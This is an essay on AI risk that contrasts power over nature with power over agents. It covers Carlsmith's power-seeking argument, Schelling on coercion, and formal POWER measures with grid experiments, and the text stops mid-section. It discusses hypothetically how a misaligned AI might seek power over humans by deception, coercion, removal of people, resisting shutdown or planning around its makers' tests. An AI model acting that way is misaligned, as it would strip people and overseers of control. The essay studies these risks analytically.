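# Power over other agents versus power over nature in arguments about misaligned AI

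## Power over nature and power over agents

Power, in its most general sense, is the ability to bring about what one wants. Power over nature is the ability to change physical things and processes as one wants, as when a farmer drains a field or an engineer bores a tunnel. Power over agents is the ability to get people or AI systems to act as one wants, or to stop them from interfering, as when an employer gets the staff to work late or the police keep a crowd out of a street.

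Many researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. In the usual account of how such a system could cause a catastrophe, it would find power useful for its goals, try to get it, and perhaps get so much that humanity lost the ability to decide its own future. People who give this account often don't say whether they mean power over nature or power over other agents. Designing a better turbine and getting a government to surrender take different abilities, and it is not obvious that a system with the first ability would also have the second.

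### Russell's division

In *Power*, Bertrand Russell (1938) distinguished power over human beings from power over "dead matter or non-human forms of life". He wrote mainly about power over people, but he said that the chief cause of change in the modern world was the increase in power over matter that science had brought. Arguments about AI need a slightly different distinction, because an AI system that pursues goals may resist, bargain and mislead much as a person can. This section therefore counts such a system as an agent.

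Russell then sorted power over people by how it influences the individual. Someone can act directly on a person's body, by imprisoning or killing him, use rewards and punishments, such as giving or withholding a job, or influence his opinions, which Russell called propaganda in the broadest sense. He put military drill in this last category because it creates habits, though he acknowledged that a drilled soldier acts without any intervening opinion.

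Physical force blurs this division. A prison wall holds a man in the way a fence holds cattle, and poison acts on his body whatever he thinks about it. Force acts on a person as a physical object that has a location and needs air and food. Enough power over nature therefore gives power over agents too, in the limited sense that it can stop them. Removal, which means ending an agent's resistance by killing or disabling it, doesn't require the agent to obey. Coercion, which means getting an agent to comply by threatening to harm it unless it does, belongs with Russell's rewards and punishments, and it works through the victim's mind. The victim has to understand the threat, believe it, and prefer giving in. A guard can keep a prisoner in a cell without meeting any of these conditions, but he can't make the prisoner dig a ditch unless all of them are met.

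Bruno Mussolini, the Italian dictator's son, wrote with relish about bombing villages from the air during Italy's invasion of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia. Russell used him to show how little a person needs to know about others to use force against them. An orator, Russell observed, needs a good deal of intuitive psychology, whereas an airman of this type needs only to know that "it is unpleasant to burn to death". Russell did not think the pattern was wholly modern, and he cited the elephants with which Carthage trampled its mutinous mercenaries, but he thought machinery was extending it. A technically trained oligarchy in control of aeroplanes, navies and power stations could, he thought, set up a dictatorship with almost no need to conciliate its subjects. Such an oligarchy could use its power over matter to control people as well as remove them. Most subjects would stay alive and obey because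 the oligarchs could threaten to cut off their food, light and heat.

### "Power to" and "power over"

Political theorists draw a related distinction, easily confused with Russell's, between "power to", which is a capacity to do something, and "power over", which is a hold that one actor has on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), the classic statement of power over comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes's definition describes power to, since he took a person's power to be his present means of obtaining some future apparent good.

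Owning a van can give someone both power to and power over. A woman with a van can move a sofa across town whenever she likes, which is power to. If her neighbour has no van and needs a sofa moved, she may be able to get him to mow her lawn first, which he would not otherwise have done. By Dahl's test, that is power over. Unlike her power to move a sofa, this power depends on the neighbour. If he finds that he can borrow his brother's van, she loses her power over him, though she can still move a sofa as easily as before.

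"Power to" covers more than power over nature. Hannah Arendt, another "power to" theorist, defined power as the human ability to act in concert, which involves other people by definition. The ability to persuade is also a power to do something, though it is exercised on people. Theorists disagree about how "power to" relates to "power over". Steven Lukes, in his later work, treated "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg held that the two are fundamentally different concepts and should not be combined into a single account.

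This dispute has some bearing on AI. If power over others is just one kind of "power to", then a general reason for wanting more "power to" looks like a reason for wanting power over others as well, at least where it is easy to get. Otherwise, the step from one to the other needs its own argument. Lukes once opposed defining power as "power to" because, he said, the definition obscures "the conflictual aspect of power".

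### The argument from power-seeking

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out what he saw as the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each one assumes those before it.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with a certain combination of properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. And those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.
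2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which, because of problems with their objectives, they seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total as a benchmark.
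5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures still open to human civilisation.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of 65%, the second 80% and the third 40%, each assuming the earlier ones held. He estimated about 5% for the whole argument, then raised that to more than 10% in May 2022. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. The first three multiply to about 21%, so his original total implies roughly a one in four chance that the remaining premises, where the systems actually seek and gain power, would all hold if the first three did.

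Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned only when it is unintended and arises from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock is not misaligned, because its objective was right. Misaligned behaviour is competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. Not all misaligned behaviour threatens the future. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. People may suffer badly, but they can notice the fault and correct it. The system becomes more dangerous if it hacks into more computers to improve its routing, or resists when operators try to take the grid away from it.

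Instrumental convergence links the harmless sort of misalignment to the dangerous sort. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, including power. In Carlsmith's version, if a system with the properties in the first premise plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that in some circumstances it will also seek power in unintended ways, because power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he lists several commonly useful means, including staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could fail. For instance, training might produce a planner that never considers plans involving unintended power, even when they would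 serve its goals, though he thinks this would be delicate to achieve.

Carlsmith offers one small piece of evidence from an experiment at OpenAI, where researchers trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even learned to lock away ramps that were of no direct use to them, because the seekers could use a ramp to get past their defences. Locking a ramp gave the hiders power over an object, but that power was useful only because it limited the other team. The setting was very simple, as Carlsmith says, and it is unclear how much planning the players did.

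Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. It does not require a single AI system to rule the world. Carlsmith points out that no one person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees are disempowered. He is concerned about AI systems imposing this loss on people who never chose it, and does not assume that humans ought always to keep power.

### From an environment to humanity

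The object of power changes over the course of Carlsmith's report. He begins with humans' control over their environment, citing the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine. These are mostly feats of power over nature, although each took thousands of cooperating people. In a footnote, he loosely defines power as whatever is useful in a particular environment to many different agents with many different goals, and refers to a formal measure of the same idea, which researchers write as POWER. This is "power to", close to what Hobbes meant. He then says that misaligned systems would work to gain and maintain "power over their environment", which would put them in an adversarial relationship with humans who want them to fail.

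The paper's abstract, however, describes such systems as having incentives to seek "power over humans", and the fourth premise uses the same phrase. The full version of that premise, a few pages later, mentions only "power". Its trillion-dollar benchmark measures damage, which a system could cause without getting anyone to obey it. The fifth premise is clearly about power over people again.

One can read this as loose wording of a sound idea. People are part of any environment an AI system would act in, and they own the money, computers and factories it might want. They would also try to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts a misaligned planner with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the clean-up. A planner that wants to keep anything against human wishes has to deal with the humans somehow. On this reading, it needs power over humans to keep everything else.

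That supports a weaker claim than the abstract's wording suggests. A system could deal with human interference by hiding from it, killing the people responsible, paying them or winning them over, and these require very different abilities. There are therefore three separate questions: which kind of power a catastrophe requires, which kind a misaligned system would seek, and which kind it could get.

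The fifth premise concerns what a catastrophe requires. Disempowerment happens to people, but it need not involve their obedience. The possible mechanisms Carlsmith names include biological weapons, ubiquitous surveillance, and attacks on the food, water, air or climate that people need to survive. He adds that a system sufficiently indifferent to those conditions could do the same harm. He also thinks a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, in which case it would depend on people's cooperation from the beginning.

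An AI system might want energy and factories but have no use for followers, or it might find that followers are the easiest way to get factories. Some critics accept that AI systems would want power but deny that this implies wanting power over people. Carlsmith's comparison with humans suggests that the difficulty of getting power strongly affects whether an agent seeks it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If an AI system can control machines and materials easily but people only with difficulty, we can infer little from the general usefulness of power about how hard the system would work to control people.

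The question between the two premises is what power a system could get, and Carlsmith calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". Success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's abilities, and his list of mechanisms includes both kinds of power. Developing technology and running automated factories are power over nature, while paying workers, making promises, blackmailing officials and manipulating politics are power over agents. Hacking may be either, depending on whether the obstacle is software or a person who can be tricked into giving up a password. A system could also have one kind of ability without the other. The first premise requires only that it beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, so a brilliant engineer that was poor at persuasion would qualify, as would a brilliant persuader that was poor at engineering.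 The persuader would face an obstacle that natural materials don't present, because the people a misaligned system wanted to control would have plans of their own, including plans for the system.

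## Why agents are harder to control than things

Suppose a landowner wants to dam a river to water her orchards, and no one lives in the valley below. She has to find out how much water the river carries in a dry August, what rock lies under the dam site and how fast silt will collect behind the wall. This may take years, and she may get it wrong. But the river won't change course in response to her surveys.

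Suppose a farmer wants to dam a river that a town downstream drinks from. The townspeople can see her surveyors and guess her plan before construction starts. They might buy the land at the dam site, find allies further down the valley, or secretly collect dynamite to destroy the dam. If she builds it anyway, they can cut down her trees. They can also offer to work for her in return for a fixed share of the water, and either side can later break that agreement.

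### Decisions and games

In the empty valley, the landowner faces a decision against nature, where the result depends on what she does and on facts that have nothing to do with her intentions. Some of those facts, such as next spring's rainfall, are matters of chance, but she can estimate the odds, and with a good enough model of the valley she can work out what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of someone who wants to kick a rock down a hill and needs to consider only things like its mass and the slope. Someone who wants to kick a person down the hill has to hide the plan until it is too late for the victim to dodge, and should expect retaliation.

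The town puts the landowner in a game in the technical sense, meaning that each side's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, she now has to ask what she can do in response to others who have beliefs about what she will do, instead of what she can do given what is likely to happen.

In an invented example, she has to bring a turbine to the site by one of two roads. The valley road is always open, while landslides close the ridge road one night in five. With no town to oppose her, she takes the valley road and the turbine always arrives. If the town has enough men to block one road, they must choose which one without knowing her route. They can foresee that she will prefer the valley road and block it, but if she switches to the ridge road for that reason, they can foresee that too.

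Her best plan is to choose at random, taking the ridge road with probability 5/9 and the valley road with probability 4/9. The turbine then has a 4/9 chance of arriving whichever road the town blocks. (If the town blocks the valley road, she gets through only if she chose the ridge road and it is open, which has probability 4/5 × 5/9 = 4/9.) No other odds guarantee her as much. The town has cut her chance of success from 100% to about 44%. She now does best by using the worse road more often than the better one, which she could not have learned by studying the roads alone.

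The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics and Society*, described the same difference as one between two devils. One is the disorder of the world, which is hard to understand but can't change its ways to confuse us. The other is an opponent who bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it when we begin to find it out. Scientists deal with the first. Wiener thought a physicist's success could therefore depend on his best moments, since nature doesn't exploit his failures, while a chess player's depends more on his worst, because an alert opponent can punish a single mistake. The landowner can lose three trial dams to the river and succeed with the fourth, but if she leaves one letter about her plans where a townsman can read it, she may not get another try.

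A misaligned AI system would have to deal with both nature and other agents. It could fail at designing a battery a hundred times and lose only time, but one failed attempt to take control might lead people to shut it down. Its makers have a similar problem, because an agent far more intelligent than humans might notice the tests they use to control it and plan around them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes the danger of rogue AI as the difficulty of controlling such agents. Still, Wiener's contrast assumes an alert opponent, and real opponents are often inattentive or slow to agree on what they have seen.

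Agents also react to what they think an action reveals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, during the Spanish conquest of Mexico, Cortez burned his ships where the Aztecs could see them. His soldiers could no longer retreat, and the Aztecs withdrew because they concluded that the commander must have good reason for his confidence. The landowner could not influence a river by burning her spare timber, but if she publicly signed contracts that would ruin her unless she finished the dam, the town might decide that she would never back down. In *On War*, Clausewitz complained that military theorists of his time looked for laws like those of the mechanical arts, although war is directed against "a living and reacting force".

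### Persuasion, payment and deception

The landowner might begin by persuading the town that the dam is a good idea, which it could be if it stops the spring floods. She needs to reach the townspeople, be understood and believed, and connect the dam to something they already want. They know she stands to profit, so they will discount what she says, and anyone who disagrees can answer her. If persuasion works, it needs little upkeep, because convinced people act for their own reasons. But they may change their minds in August, when they can compare her forecasts with their actual water supply.

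Inducement means offering a benefit in return for compliance. The landowner must have something the town values more than the water it would give up, and she must find someone who can accept on the whole town's behalf, since one farmer who refuses to sell may be able to hold up the dam. Whoever goes first also risks being cheated. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an example based on Hobbes, in which two neighbours agree to help build each other's houses. Once the first house is up, its owner can save himself work by breaking his promise. The other neighbour can foresee this, and may refuse to begin or even strike first. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to punish people who break their word. If no court has authority over both the landowner and the town, they can divide the deal into small instalments, so that neither side ever has much to gain by cheating. Some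 deals also require continuing payments. She can buy a field with one payment, but if she rents it, she will owe rent for as long as she uses it.

Deception gets people to act on false beliefs. She might tell the town that her surveyors are looking for copper. For this to work, she has to know what the townspeople will find plausible and what they can check, and every worker who knows the truth has to keep quiet. She also has to keep the story consistent with everything the town sees, including each new wagonload of cement. If the town finds out, it will probably distrust her later promises, even the honest ones. But she may need the lie only until the dam is finished. After that, the town would have to get her to take it down, which is usually thought harder than stopping her from building it.

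### Brute force and threats

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which is taking what you want, from coercion, which is making someone give it to you. Brute force succeeds or fails according to the opponent's strength, whatever the opponent wants. Coercion exploits what the opponent wants and fears. Force, he wrote, works against "weeds or floods as well as against armies", so the landowner can hold back a river with a wall. But a threat of pain only works on a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose.

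Schelling claims that force alone can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. We can drag a horse to water, but we can't make it drink. A policeman who knocks a man unconscious has to carry him to jail. If he instead uses a hold that hurts only when the man resists, the man walks there himself.

The same act can be force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Schelling's example is the American campaigns against the Comanches. Hunting them down to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same. Similarly, the landowner is using force if she burns the town's boats to stop a raid on her dam, but she is trying to coerce the town if she burns them to make it give up its claim to the river.

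Like the prisoner ordered to dig a ditch, the townspeople have to understand the landowner's threat and believe it. She also has to know what they value, and they have to believe that she won't hurt them if they agree. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, count this assurance as a necessary part of coercion. A more believable threat can make the assurance less believable. If she could flood the town whenever she liked, the townspeople would easily believe her threat, but they might wonder what would stop her from flooding the town after they gave in. Giving in also has to be better for them than the harm she threatens. In a constant-sum game, where one side gains only what the other loses, no such bargain is available.

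Some threats are believable even when no one states them. In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling draws the rough dividing line at the national border. Other states assume that a country will defend its homeland, but a country that threatens to fight abroad has to make the threat believable. Similarly, the town hardly needs to announce that it will defend its wells, but if the landowner says she will send armed men down the valley over some apples, the town may think she is bluffing.

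Being stronger doesn't protect an agent from threats. Schelling pointed out that opposing strengths can cancel out, but one side's pain does not reduce the other's. A town too weak to stop someone from building a dam can still burn the builder's orchards every autumn. Schelling's own example was the Jews in Palestine in the late 1940s, who could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear through terrorism to influence the British decision.

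Disputes between states give some idea of how often coercion fails. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), the political scientist Todd Sechser collected 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. Scholars call such threats compellent, while deterrent threats aim to keep things as they are. Many think compelling is harder than deterring, and Sechser lists their explanations. The state making a compellent threat has to act first, which makes the threat less believable. Giving in is humiliating and may invite further demands, and people resist losses especially hard.

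Even very strong states often fail to coerce weak ones. Phil Haun's thesis *On death ground* found that coercion had succeeded in just over half of the crises between great powers and weak states since the First World War. His book *Coercion, Survival, and War* reports that weak states resisted in half of the cases where the United States tried to coerce them after 1945, and that half of those cases were settled only by war. Sechser's *Goliath's Curse* (2010) suggests one reason. A state that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in, which can hurt it more than meeting the demand would. A challenger could make up for this with side payments or smaller demands, but Sechser argues that military strength worsens the information problems that make this difficult.

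These figures may leave out the easiest successes, because governments rarely have to make explicit threats against states that have already given way. A critic on the political science blog Duck of Minerva also objected that results drawn from Sechser's data make military weakness look like an asset, which he found hard to reconcile with earlier research. The safer conclusion is that a large advantage in weapons and industry, which are products of power over nature, does not reliably make others obey. It would be rash to go further and conclude that weak states coerce better than strong ones.

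When coercion does work, it can take little effort, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out. Schelling noted that Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, though the threat of violence made the Danes submit. But the landowner has to remain able to hurt the townspeople and to check whether they are complying. If she sends her guards home, someone may open the sluice.

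To remove the townspeople, the landowner needs only enough strength to overcome theirs. Until she has finished, she still has to anticipate their responses, because they can hide, fortify the town or attack first if they learn of her plan. Allies or survivors may take revenge. If there are none, she doesn't have to do anything more to control the town, and only the river is left to deal with. She also loses everything the townspeople could have done for her. Schelling tells how Genghis Khan at first killed the people he defeated because he thought his safety required it, and later found captives more useful alive, since he could drive them ahead of his army as hostages. A landowner who needs fruit pickers in October also has a reason to keep the townspeople alive. How much an AI system would lose by removing people would depend on how much it still needed them to do.

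### When people are easier than rivers

People can also be much easier to deal with than things, although so far the town has looked like the harder obstacle. The landowner has to build a reservoir to get more water out of a river in August, but she might get the town to use less just by asking or paying. People also bring their own skill to a task. A hired crew can find and mend a leak that the contract didn't mention, whereas a machine built to dig will do nothing about it. Schelling thought the power to hurt was potentially more versatile than brute force for a related reason, because a threat might induce a person to do anything he is able to do.

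The ability to think ahead can even weaken a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a story from Plato about a soldier waiting for an enemy attack. If his side is going to win, it probably doesn't need him, and if it is going to lose, staying will only get him killed. If every soldier reasons this way, they all run, though each would have preferred that everyone stay and fight. The landowner might defeat a town full of willing defenders by making each family doubt that its neighbours will fight, but she can't weaken a flood this way.

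Large numbers of people can also be easier to predict than a few. According to the same encyclopedia entry, a monopolist with many small customers can set prices without game theory, as long as no customer buys enough to have bargaining power. If the landowner sold water to ten thousand households, she would need a good estimate of demand but wouldn't have to guess what each household expected of her. She would need game theory again if the households joined together and refused to pay.

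Software agents can be even easier to control in one respect, because their owners can copy them. Someone who wants to know how an AI system will react to an offer or a threat can try it on one copy, then start again with a fresh one. The landowner can't do this with the mayor, and an AI system couldn't do it with the people it wanted to control. It could practise on simulations of them, but these would be useful only as far as they were accurate.

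A plan to control nature can fail even though nature doesn't oppose it. A crack in the rock may drain the reservoir, or a flood larger than any on record may carry away the dam. Wiener admitted that uncovering nature's workings may take all our resources, but he also said that the physicist has all the time in the world for his experiments. The landowner doesn't have that time if her trees will die this summer. A good model of the valley would be enough for her to act on, but she may not get one in time, while an agreement with the town might take a month. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* treats complete mastery of nature as no more attainable than complete mastery of other people.

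The town may even want the dam. A reservoir could hold back the spring floods that fill the town's cellars and release the water in late summer, when both the town and the orchards run short. The townspeople would have a reason to help her build and maintain it. But in a year too dry for the reservoir to supply both, any water she takes for her trees would leave less for the town.

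## When one side's power is the other side's loss

In a dry summer, the landowner and the town each have to do without whatever river water the other takes. A wet winter or a second reservoir would leave both with more. But more water wouldn't let them both control the dam, because if they disagree about when to open the sluice, only one of them can have the final say. Similarly, two farmers can both learn to farm better without either farming worse, but they can't both command each other.

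Hobbes made a general claim of this kind in *The Elements of Law*, written in 1640. He listed sources of power, including strength, knowledge, riches, authority and friends. But because one person's power hinders another's, he concluded that power was only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If the landowner and the town each hire ten guards, neither gains power by this measure. If she then hires two more, she gains power and the town loses it, although the town still has ten guards.

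This reasoning applies only where people hinder each other. Hobbes lists knowledge as a form of power, but a farmer who learns about soil doesn't weaken her neighbour unless they want the same field or the same customers. His better-known definition of power, as present means to a future good, doesn't mention other people. Field (2014) argues that Hobbes's concept of political power changed between his early works, including the *Elements*, and his later ones.

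People can also have power over each other in different matters. The mayor's doctor can order him to stay in bed, and the mayor can make the doctor move her practice out of an unsafe building. Neither power reduces the other. This is less clear for the power to stop others from interfering. The landowner may be able to stop the town from opening the sluice while the town can stop her from closing it. Each then has power over the other, but neither can move the sluice.

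### Positional goods

A positional good is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without clearly defining it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as paintings by Old Masters, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Who gets them usually depends on how people rank in something else. If three good jobs are open, the three best-qualified applicants get them, however good the others are. Each applicant therefore has a reason to study longer, but if they all do, there are still only three jobs. Hirsch called such competition a zero-sum game. Tyssedal considers this only roughly right, because the supply of some of these goods can grow a little. The competition can also leave people worse off overall,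 since they spend more time and money competing for the same number of places.

Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, reserved the term "positional goods" for goods like power and status. People could share a beautiful valley equally, and each could enjoy it alone, but nobody can exercise power unless somebody else is subject to it. In Pagano's example, Robinson Crusoe has no use for the idea of a positional good until Friday arrives on his island. Pagano expressed the difference between goods as the fraction of one person's consumption that also falls to the other. The fraction is 0 when Crusoe eats a fish, because Friday gets none of it. It is 1 when Crusoe lights a beacon to attract ships, because the beacon helps Friday just as much. It is −1 when Crusoe commands Friday, because Friday gets an equal but negative amount of power.

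According to Pagano, people spend too little on public goods like the beacon and too much on positional ones. Suppose a guard costs the landowner 3, gives her an advantage worth 5 and leaves the town 5 worse off. She gains 2 by hiring him, although the two sides together lose 3. The town then has the same reason to hire a guard, and when it does, the advantages cancel out and each side is 3 worse off than before anyone hired one. Pagano's own example is national security. Citizens of one country share it as a public good, but it may make people in a rival country less secure, and the two countries can end up in a wasteful arms race.

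Pagano also thought that competition for position could go on without limit. Someone who wants riches to enjoy them may eventually have enough, but someone who wants to be richer than others may never, because the others can catch up. Similarly, an AI system that needed electricity to run a factory could reach a point where more electricity was of little use. If it also needed to be stronger than anyone who might interfere with the factory, the strength it needed would depend on how strong they became.

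### A measure of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines POWER, the formal measure that Carlsmith mentions, which captures how well an agent can do on average over many possible goals. The paper models a decision against nature, with only one agent. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its actions affect which state comes next. A reward function, which stands for a goal, assigns a number to each state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ closer to 1 is more far-sighted. The optimal value of a state, V\*, is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting there can expect.

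The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for the current state. The average covers the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent can't change its current state. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average reward per step.

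Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its current state expects an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can either stay put or move permanently to one other state, it will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4. A shut-down agent is like the agent that can't leave its state. Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Critics doubt that this tells us much about real AI systems.

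The result depends on which goals we average over. If we were sure that the agent's only goal was to be shut down, no state would have more POWER than the one where it is shut down. Using a more abstract framework, Tarsney (2025) reached a related conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

An agent alone on an island can have a lot of POWER without anyone else having less. To find out when one agent's gain in POWER reduces another's, we need a model with more than one agent.

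### Constant-sum games

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) defines a player's POWER as the best payoff it could expect if the other players kept playing as they do now, averaged over the goals it might have. Someone working on a group project has a lot of POWER if her teammates do whatever she asks, and very little if they sabotage everything she does.

The theorem is about constant-sum games, where the players' gains always add up to the same total. It shows that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two are equal exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

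A player's POWER is the best it could do against the others, so it is at least the player's expected payoff. The two are equal only if the player is already doing as well as it can. The players' expected payoffs add up to the constant, so their POWER adds up to at least the constant, and to more if any player could do better.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the matcher wins 1 from the opponent, and otherwise the opponent wins 1 from the matcher. The gains always add up to zero.

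| How they play | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Matcher shows heads 70% of the time, opponent 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both show heads 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In matching pennies, if both players always show heads, the matcher wins every time. But the opponent has just as much POWER, because it could win every time by switching to tails. Stavrianos gave the example of two beginners playing chess. Only one of them can win, but each has the power to win, since a strong player in either one's place would easily beat the other.

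When the matcher shows heads 70% of the time, the opponent could always show tails. It would then win 70% of the time and lose 30%, so its POWER is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The matcher's habit doesn't change its own POWER. Against an opponent who shows heads half the time, it breaks even on average whatever it does. More generally, if the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's POWER is |2q − 1| and the opponent's is |2p − 1|. Each player's POWER depends only on how the other plays, so playing better can reduce the opponent's POWER but can't increase the player's own.

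Stavrianos generalized the theorem into a principle he called power-scarcity. In games with several players, one player's gain in POWER tends to reduce another's. As players improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit. Stavrianos connected this with an earlier conjecture that agents won't fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced.

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, at first thought the theorem only restated the obvious point that in a constant-sum game, one player's better play leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had initially doubted the theorem because he expected the sum to stay constant however the players played. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it strange that the players' total POWER increases as they all play worse. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would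 be misleading because it would make a changing total appear constant.

Kokotajlo's point matters for the argument about AI because bad players' additional POWER consists of chances to exploit each other's mistakes, and they can't all use those chances successfully. If an AI system became much better at a game while people played as before, its POWER would stay the same, but people would lose POWER because they could no longer exploit its mistakes. The system might still win much more often, but POWER wouldn't reflect this because it measures what players could do.

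### When the total can grow

The theorem doesn't cover games whose total can change, and most dealings between people are of this kind. Suppose the landowner and the town each decide whether to work on a reservoir. If both work, each gets 3. A side that works alone gets 0, and a side that stays at home gets 1 whatever the other does. Each side has a POWER of 3 if both work and 1 if both stay at home. Both outcomes are equilibria, because neither side could do better by changing only its own choice, but total POWER is 6 in the first and 2 in the second. A side that starts working increases the other's POWER. Stavrianos suspected that total POWER is as high as possible when players have identical goals, with constant-sum games at the other extreme. He left the cases in between to later research.

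Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems the goal of increasing people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how well each person around it could achieve many possible goals, combines the estimates and tries to increase the result. The robot doesn't need to know which goals the people actually have. If people were already playing a constant-sum game as well as they could, a robot couldn't increase their total POWER by helping them play better. It would have to change the game, for example by giving them more to share.

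Shared goals don't remove the problem of power over other agents. Li and Dennis's *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* considers AI systems that learn to work as a team. If training rewards only success at the task, power can become so concentrated that one agent's failure or hostility would ruin the results for everyone. The agents gain and lose together, which is as far from a constant-sum game as possible, but each still depends on whichever agent the team can't do without.

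### Agents with unrelated goals

A misaligned AI system might have no interest in harming people, because its goals might have nothing to do with theirs. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this case in a series of posts ending with *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They simulated two agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system.

The first grid was three by three. At each step, each agent could move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it was. Both could occupy the same cell, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 possible arrangements of the two agents. Each agent had its own randomly chosen reward for each arrangement.

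The human learned first, finding the best way to move for each of many possible goals while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human's behaviour and let the AI learn its best response for each of its own goals. They chose this order because they expected a powerful AI system to learn so much faster than people that we would seem to be standing still. Finally, they calculated both agents' POWER in each of the 81 arrangements and checked whether arrangements that gave one agent high POWER also gave the other high POWER.

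When the two agents always had the same goals, the correlation between their POWER was 1, so they gained and lost it together. The human did slightly better when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner than when they swapped places, because the AI was better at pursuing their common goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The human had less POWER when the AI had more options. Harris and Suo called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

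They then mixed the two cases to find out how similar the goals had to be for the conflict to disappear. The correlation between the agents' POWER rose to zero when their goals had a correlation of about 0.2. Below that, arrangements that were good for one agent still tended to be bad for the other.

The two agents in this experiment couldn't block or push each other. The human suffered only because its rewards changed whenever the AI moved. Harris and Suo found that the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was, so the AI had little to gain by restricting the human, although the human would have benefited from restricting the AI.

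### A corridor and a frozen opponent

The follow-up used a maze with 31 open cells, again with unrelated goals. Harris and Suo first let the agents pass through each other, as before, and then added a rule that they couldn't share a cell. For short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), the rule weakened the conflict, changing the correlation between their POWER from −0.54 to −0.45. Both agents had more POWER when they kept apart, because they blocked each other's way when they were adjacent.

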